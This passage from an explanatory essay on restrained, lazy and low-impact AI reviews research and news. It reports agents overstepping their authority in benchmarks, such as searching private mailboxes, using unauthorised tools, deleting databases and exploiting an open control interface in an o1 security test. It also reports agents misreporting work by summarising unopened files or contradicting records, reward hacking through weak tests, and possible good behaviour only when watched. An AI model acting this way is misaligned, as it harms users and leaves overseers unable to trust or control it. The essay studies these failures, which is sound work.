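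Caldwell and colleagues describe the benchmark as a pilot. They expect that agents with a permitted way to reach the goal would exceed their scope less often. The search for a hidden code also resembles a well-known type of hacking contest, so a model might suspect that it is being tested. It could then behave more carefully than usual, or treat the rules as part of a game.

### When a permitted route exists

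In most real work, an agent can succeed without exceeding its authority. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stay within their authority, using a benchmark of 648 tasks in seven areas, including finance, security and office work. Each task is meant to have a permitted route that takes some effort and a tempting shortcut that the agent isn't authorized to take. For example, an agent has to write a follow-up email to a customer. The contact record it already has contains enough information, but it can improve the draft by searching the customer's private history and a manager's mailbox.

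Many of the limits are unstated, so the agent has to infer them from professional norms and workplace policy. Cao and colleagues say that an agent drifts when it collects data it shouldn't, uses tools it has no permission for, expands the task, or keeps going after it should have stopped. They tested 13 models in 25,207 runs. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Completed the task | Drifted | Completed it without drifting |
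|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The six most capable models, which each completed at least 90% of their tasks, drifted in 43% to 61% of runs. Ministral-3-14B was less capable but completed more tasks without drifting than any other model. Llama-4-Maverick hardly ever drifted, but even in the runs where it stayed within its authority, it completed only about a quarter of the tasks.

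Most of this drift was avoidable, since for 86% of the tasks that Cao and colleagues analysed, at least one run by some model succeeded without drifting. The drift was also consistent. If one of the three models most prone to drift drifted on a task at all, it did so in about 85% of its attempts at that task.

The benchmark has two weaknesses. A person who checked 20 of the tasks judged the permitted route workable in only 70% of them, so some tasks may have left agents little choice but to drift. The selection of tasks may also have exaggerated the trend. Cao and colleagues kept a task only if agents drifted in at least two of eight trial runs, four of which used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. That model later had the highest rate of drift of all 13, as one might expect if the tasks were partly chosen because it drifted on them.

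Changing the program around the model worked less well here than in OpenHands. Having one component plan the task and another carry it out cut Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's drift rate from 61% to 8%, but among the runs that didn't drift, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%. Most of the apparent restraint came from getting less done, as in *RLVP*, where agents avoided penalties by doing nothing useful.

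### Does restraint fall as capability rises?

Cao and colleagues conclude that more capable models drift more, while Caldwell and colleagues conclude that capability and restraint are separate properties. Yet both benchmarks show restraint falling as capability rises, although ScopeBench has one large exception, Opus 4.8, at the top of its capability range. Across the eight models in ScopeBench, the correlation between getting the code when no limits are set and staying in scope when they are is about −0.7, or about −0.9 without Opus 4.8.

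That exception shows that a more capable model can also be more restrained. Opus 4.8 got the code 10 percentage points more often than Sonnet 4.6 when there were no limits, but it also stayed in scope 35.6 points more often when there were limits. ScopeBench also contains two pairs of equally capable models whose restraint differs by 10 or 11 points, though with only 30 tasks, gaps of that size could be due to chance. The benchmark by Cao and colleagues gives better evidence that models of similar capability can differ in restraint. Its five Qwen models all completed between 90% and 93% of their tasks, yet their rates of drift ranged from 43% to 61%, and the largest model had the lowest rate.

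Part of the overall trend is probably due to weak models being unable to break the rules. An agent that never finds the internal page for reassigning a ticket can't misuse it. Among models capable enough to break the rules, the differences may come from how their developers trained them, but neither benchmark can isolate the cause.

Sonnet 4.6, the only model in all three benchmarks, overstepped at rates that varied widely with the situation. It did so in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, 27.7% in Claude Code, 57.1% in the tests by Cao and colleagues and 65.6% in ScopeBench. These figures don't estimate how often it would overstep in ordinary use, because the researchers filled all three benchmarks with temptations to do so.

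Developers have found the same problem in their own tests. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model planned for public release in October, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). One of the leading developers therefore couldn't get its newest model to keep to its scope reliably enough for release, though this doesn't show that the model was less restrained than earlier ones, because OpenAI may have raised its standards. Agents that overstepped have also deleted company databases, in cases cited by Qu and colleagues, and broken into other organisations, as OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed.

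### Holding a quantity at a target

An agent can stay within its permissions and still fail to stop when it has done enough. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas et al., 2025) tested whether language models can hold a quantity at a target level over many steps, as a body regulates its temperature. Going over the target was as bad as falling short. In other tests, the models had to use a renewable resource without exhausting it, or balance several goals at once.

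The models often did well at first, and in some trials they succeeded to the end. In others, they later began to increase one quantity without limit, ignoring the target and any other goals, and they usually didn't recover. This failure is simpler than the endless checking of an agent with a capped goal, because the models increased the quantity past a level they had been holding.

Pihlakas and colleagues take this as a sign that language models lean towards maximising a single quantity, even though they seem to understand balance. But language models also tend to continue patterns in their recent text, so a model that had raised a number several times in a row might keep raising it for that reason alone. A new task could help distinguish the two explanations, because a pattern would have to build up again but a leaning towards maximising might appear at once. Under either explanation, a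 few correct steps are weak evidence that an agent will hold a target for long.

### Agents without a clear task

If models had a strong drive to do as much as possible, it might show when they had no task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and its notes from one cycle became its starting point for the next.

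In seven of the 18 runs, the agent set itself a project. One agent running on OpenAI's o3 spent its time inventing an algorithm based on ant colonies and writing code it could not run. In four runs, the agent experimented on its own thinking, and in the other seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature. The agent set itself a project in every run with GPT-5 or o3 and wrote philosophy in every run with Claude Opus 4.1.

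No agent chose to do nothing, but the set-up hardly allowed it. The program restarted each agent whenever it finished, and its instructions required it to choose what to explore. The agents could also do little except keep notes and message an operator, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have tried to gain resources.

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, gave agents more to work with by creating records for four public services: a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and a programme for monitoring waterways. Each set contained problems the agent had authority to deal with, such as overdue reviews and missing data. Ten models, many of them small or now fairly old, worked through 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns each.

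In three-quarters of the runs, the instructions were open-ended, such as "Do what you want." The agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs but produced a document or gave themselves a task in only 18.7%. In the remaining runs, the agents had to write a short summary of the files. They produced something in 86.0% of these runs but read the records in only half, so many summarised files they hadn't opened.

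A more natural instruction, to look at the files and see what needed doing, changed little for most models. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which worked on at least one of the problems in 87% of its runs but in 35% wrote a file that contradicted the records. Kozachek and Srivastava see neglected work and inaccurate documents as the main near-term risk in such settings, since their agents rarely tried to exceed their authority. An agent that ignores an overdue review of a hospital's staffing can harm patients even if it changes nothing.

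The idle agents had little effect on the records but spent a great deal of effort. In about 80% of the open-ended runs, they wrote no file and kept going until they ran out of turns or time. Across all the runs, they spent more than a quarter of their turns rereading files. The AI that switches off a mail server with a single command does the reverse, having a large effect with little effort. A lack of results is therefore poor evidence that an agent aims to save effort.

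It is also poor evidence that the agent wants to leave things as they are. In its reasoning, the agent mentioned needing an instruction in about a third of the open-ended runs, but said that the files should stay unchanged in only 0.8%.

### Keeping to a scope and having little impact

A limit on scope sets what an agent may do, while a limit on impact sets how much it may change. The table shows that an agent can keep to one limit and break the other.

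| | Within scope | Outside scope |
|---|---|---|
| Small change | Deleting two junk files when asked to tidy up | Searching a manager's mailbox to improve an email |
| Large change | Erasing a whole server at its owner's request | Deleting the only copy of a database's passwords |

The most common kind of violation that Cao and colleagues found was collecting too much data. A measure that only compared the files before and after would miss this, because searching the mailbox does not change its contents. The same measure would penalise an agent for erasing the server even if the owner wanted it erased. Relative reachability would also have trouble distinguishing the junk from the passwords, because deleting either file without a copy makes some earlier states impossible to reach. The difference is in what the user wants, which a statement of scope can specify.

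Keeping an AI to its assigned task limits its effects only as much as the person who sets the task chooses. Anthropic hopes that future agents could compress decades of scientific progress into a few years, which would have an enormous impact even if the agents never exceeded their instructions. A superintelligence that always kept to its task would still be dangerous if someone with the authority to instruct it gave it a reckless one.

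A statement of scope can also leave gaps. If the office with the spam problem didn't say that its mail server had to stay on, switching it off might be within scope. A good impact measure would discourage this without a specific rule, but the AI might still read private mail whenever doing so changed nothing the measure tracked. To prevent both, a designer would need to combine a limit on scope with an impact measure.

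A stated scope has one advantage when an agent could delegate its work to other agents. The user can forbid it to start them, without having to estimate what they would do to the world. Someone still has to decide what counts as an agent, and the ban works only if the first agent obeys it. The benchmark by Cao and colleagues doesn't test such a ban, because each of its tasks involves a single agent and a single user.

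## What does a lazy or low-impact AI cost its maker?

A restrained AI is less useful to its maker when it leaves work undone or does it less well. The loss depends on the task, because some useful jobs take little effort and change little, while others require a lot of effort or large changes.

### Small errands and large cures

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes Yudkowsky's idea for an AI that is restrained but still useful. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) The AI would follow a series of orders, each of which it could complete with limited effort and resources. It could ask its users questions before and during the work, and would need only as much power as the task required. Its designers would also have less to specify. Explaining what it means to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard, but perhaps easier than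 explaining everything people value. The article suggests that this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* illustrates a small errand with Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. If the broomstick only needs a 95% chance of having the cauldron at least 90% full by one o'clock, it can fetch a few buckets of water and then stop. However, the article adds that every part of the AI would need a similar limit. A component that tried to improve the broomstick's memory as far as possible might never finish, even if the cauldron was full.

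An AI with a strong impact penalty could sort mail or fix a bug, but it would not release a cure for a common disease, because the effects would be too large. Millions of people would live longer, hospitals would lose income and the population would grow. If its designers lowered the penalty's weight, μ, until it released the cure, they would also permit unwanted changes of the same size.

Finding a cure may take years of computing and thousands of failed ideas, but the formula changes very little until people make the drug. A low-impact AI could therefore do the research and leave production and release to people, while a lazy one might give up on the research.

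Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar division of labour. It suggests building AIs that carry out well-defined tasks with a fixed set of resources, and argues that inventing cures takes deep expertise but rarely full autonomy. This is plausible as long as people can check the result. Clinical trials would reveal many faults in a drug designed by a superintelligence, but perhaps not one that took decades to appear.

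Involving people in every large decision could also require a very large number of decisions. In the discussion below *Task-directed AGI*, one commenter points out that people may need advice from other AIs to decide, and those AIs may need human decisions too. If each decision raised ten more, there would be 10,000 after four rounds. The commenter would rather have the AI ask only occasionally and otherwise predict what people would say. The reply was that a low-impact AI could ask only about the large effects it expected, which might be much easier than predicting people accurately. The commenter expected wrong predictions to lead to ordinary mistakes, but the other side feared that the AI would find a plan that people would approve by mistake and that would kill them.

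### DeepMind's verdict on limited optimisation

Shah and colleagues see the appeal of satisficers and quantilisers, since finding a way to cheat may take more optimisation pressure than doing the job properly. But they expect a "significant performance cost", because these designs restrict all of the agent's planning and execution uniformly. They therefore don't expect the added safety to justify the lost performance.

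A uniform limit could make an agent fail far more often on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and one mistake ruins the result. The best action at each step always works, but 2% of the actions in the top tenth don't. A maximiser always finishes, while a quantiliser that picks at random from the top tenth at every step finishes only 0.98^50, or about 36%, of the time. If no step offered a high-scoring harmful action, the limit has made nothing safer. Limiting only the dangerous steps would cause fewer failures, but the designer would have to know which steps were dangerous, and quantilisers appeal to designers largely because they don't require such knowledge.

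The verdict is a forecast, since Shah and colleagues note that researchers have yet to test most of these methods in the most advanced systems. Their plan also covers AI that matches roughly the top 1% of skilled adults and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later work. The verdict concerns limits on an AI's planning while it is in use, whereas limits during training can improve performance, as the KL penalty did in some of the experiments on reward hacking.

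*MONA* (2025) lists similar drawbacks. Restricting an agent to a set of safe actions can work in low-risk settings but doesn't suit a general-purpose AI, and it is hard to judge what counts as "good enough" for a quantiliser. The paper's own method limits how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. Normally, a programming agent that writes both the tests and the code could learn to write weak tests that its code will pass. Under this method, an overseer rewards the agent for tests that look useful, whether or not the code later passes them. Shah and colleagues are more hopeful about this approach. It has prevented this kind of cheating in experiments with language models, though a crude version could leave an agent unable to make long-term plans.

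### The commercial argument against restraint

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a series of posts from 2024, Yudkowsky imagines that OpenAI builds an AI that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. OpenAI would call this a failure and build another. He expects the same to happen to any easygoing AI, because companies want to sell systems that can cure cancer and ageing, which requires persistence. He argues that a more persistent AI will always be a little more profitable, and that if OpenAI stopped, Meta or a start-up would continue.

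Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It* that companies wouldn't train their AIs to be lazy, because the training would be expensive and would make persistent agents less profitable. They add in the book's supplement that users don't want an AI to be lazy about their requests, and companies don't want it to be lazy about keeping users engaged.

Yudkowsky's example of persistence is OpenAI's o1, which had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code in a security test. The software failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model searched the network and found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake. When it couldn't repair the software, it started a new copy with a command that displayed the code. Yudkowsky argues that this persistence came from the same training that made o1 good at difficult questions. In his view, rewarding reasoning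 that led to correct answers taught the model to notice errors and try other approaches.

A customer whose server won't start might be delighted with a persistent agent, but might not want it to use an interface that someone left open by accident. Persistence affects how many approaches an agent tries, while scope determines which ones it may use. Training can separate the two to some extent, as it did in Shen's experiment.

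### When GPT-4 became lazy

In late 2023, ChatGPT users complained that the underlying model, GPT-4, had become lazy. *ChatGPT users complain the AI is getting lazy and sassy* (Griffin, 2023) reports that a person who asked for code might get a small part of it and instructions to fill in the rest. OpenAI replied that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November and that "model behavior can be unpredictable" (The Decoder, *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*). The company said that two training runs on the same data could produce models with noticeably different personalities.

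On 25 January, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced a new version of GPT-4 Turbo, the latest and cheapest form of GPT-4, "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". The Decoder noted that OpenAI didn't say what it had fixed. In early February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy", as quoted in Nagpaul's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (2024).

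The makers of Aider, a programming tool that works with language models, measured laziness in GPT-4 Turbo with 89 tasks that tended to make it leave comments such as "add logic here" in place of code. The November version scored only 20% in the original format for editing code. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* reports that a different format greatly reduced the problem without any change to the model. Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* found that OpenAI's January version, which was meant to fix the problem, did better than November's in the original format but worse in the new one, and seemed lazier overall. Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) reports that the April version scored 34% and was the laziest GPT-4 Turbo by a significant margin.

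Yudkowsky and Soares say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI companies retrained lazy models to push harder. The GPT-4 episode supports the commercial part of their argument, since OpenAI responded to the complaints within weeks. It also supports their claim that developers have poor control over such traits. But customers put up with some laziness. By the time of the January fix, over 70% of requests from OpenAI's GPT-4 API customers (who use the model in their own software) had moved to GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI said this was because it was cheaper, had more recent knowledge and could handle longer inputs. A restrained AI might also sell if it had other advantages.

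This laziness also differed from the kind safety researchers want, in which a model does nothing beyond its task. The model left out part of what users had asked for, which doesn't show that it would have avoided extra actions. For example, a model could leave a program half finished and still delete the user's only backup.

### Which kinds of restraint sell

Users complained about excess too. Nagpaul reports that some asked ChatGPT for a short summary and got an essay, and one who asked for three or four sentences got ten. People who let an agent work on their files have more to lose, so they have a reason to pay for one that doesn't change files it shouldn't. Such restraint need not make an agent less useful, since OpenHands overstepped less often than the other programs in its benchmark and completed slightly more tasks. Overreach can also delay a product, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1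 Astra. These examples show that too much initiative can cost a developer money, but not how much extra customers would pay for restraint.

A simple calculation shows which kinds of restraint are likely to be profitable. Let L be the sales that a developer loses by making its AI more restrained, D the cost to the developer of an accident, and Δp the reduction in the chance of one. Restraint pays if

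Δp × D > L.

Suppose that having an AI ask before it deletes files costs its developer $1 million a year in sales, but makes the developer 10 percentage points less likely to lose a $50 million contract. Asking saves $5 million on average, so it is worth doing. Now suppose a company worth $100 billion could lower the yearly chance of a global disaster by 1 percentage point by restraining its AI, at a cost of $2 billion. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so the restraint would save it at most $1 billion on average, which is less than the restraint costs. If the disaster would cost the world $10 trillion, the same restraint would save the world $100 billion on average.

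Customers are therefore most likely to reward restraint that protects them and benefits them soon enough to notice, such as staying within scope or asking before deleting something. They have less reason to pay for restraint that protects strangers, prevents harm many years later, or makes ordinary results worse. A general limit on how hard an AI searches fits all three descriptions. Customers also judge an agent by what they see it do, so one that behaves well only when someone might notice could sell as well as one that always does.

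The demand for agents that check with their users may not last either. Shah and colleagues point out that today's agents are so unreliable that much of this checking is needed even apart from safety. As agents improve, users may prefer fewer interruptions, and safety could then become the only reason for agents to keep checking.

### One restrained AI among many

Suppose each of ten developers has an independent 5% chance of building an AI that causes a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If one developer makes its AI perfectly safe, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.95^9, or about 37%. The drop may be even smaller if customers switch to the other nine and help pay for more powerful systems.

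Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* illustrates the problem with the example of an AI that can only write mathematical proofs. A separate program checks each proof, reports whether it is valid, and deletes it. This AI might be very safe, but it would do nothing to stop other people from building dangerous ones. Nobody has explained how knowing which theorems are provable could save the world, either. According to the article, humanity probably could not coordinate well enough to build only this kind of AI.

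A more useful limited AI might perform what Arbital's *Pivotal act* calls a pivotal act, a single action that greatly changes humanity's prospects. In one example, an AI copies fifty researchers into a computer simulation that runs fast enough to give them almost unlimited time to work out how to make AI safe. They might still fail, but they would no longer be racing the rest of the world on equal terms. Such an act is an enormous change, so a low-impact AI wouldn't do it unless its designers exempted it from the penalty. They would then have to rule out every harmful way of carrying it out.

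### What developers would have to agree on

Shah and colleagues want broader agreement on standards, to prevent competition from causing a "race to the bottom on safety". Yudkowsky thinks the only answer is an international treaty to shut down the development of superintelligence everywhere. An agreement that still allowed superintelligence, as long as it was restrained, would need to settle several questions:

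- **What the limit is.** A rule that every AI must be a quantiliser would mean little without a maximum q and an approved base distribution. A rule requiring an impact penalty would have to specify the measure, the baseline and the weight.
- **What it covers.** It would have to include helpers, successors and later training, as well as the program that runs the model, since this strongly affects how often an agent oversteps.
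- **Who must comply.** The agreement would need a way to decide which AIs are capable enough to fall under it, and to include developers in every country that could build one.

Checking would be harder still, because inspectors can't yet tell from a trained model's parameters how much restraint it has learned. They would need access to training records and the finished model, and tests that the model couldn't recognise. They would also have to repeat the tests after every significant update and confirm that the model in use was the one they had tested. A complete ban on large training runs would probably be easier to check, because inspectors could look for the computers and their electricity use, but it would mean giving up the benefits of more capable AI.

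Each developer would also be tempted to cheat. If restraint made every AI on the market less useful, a company that secretly removed it would have the best product. Someone who stole a restrained model might be able to train the restraint away, so the agreement would have to require good security as well.
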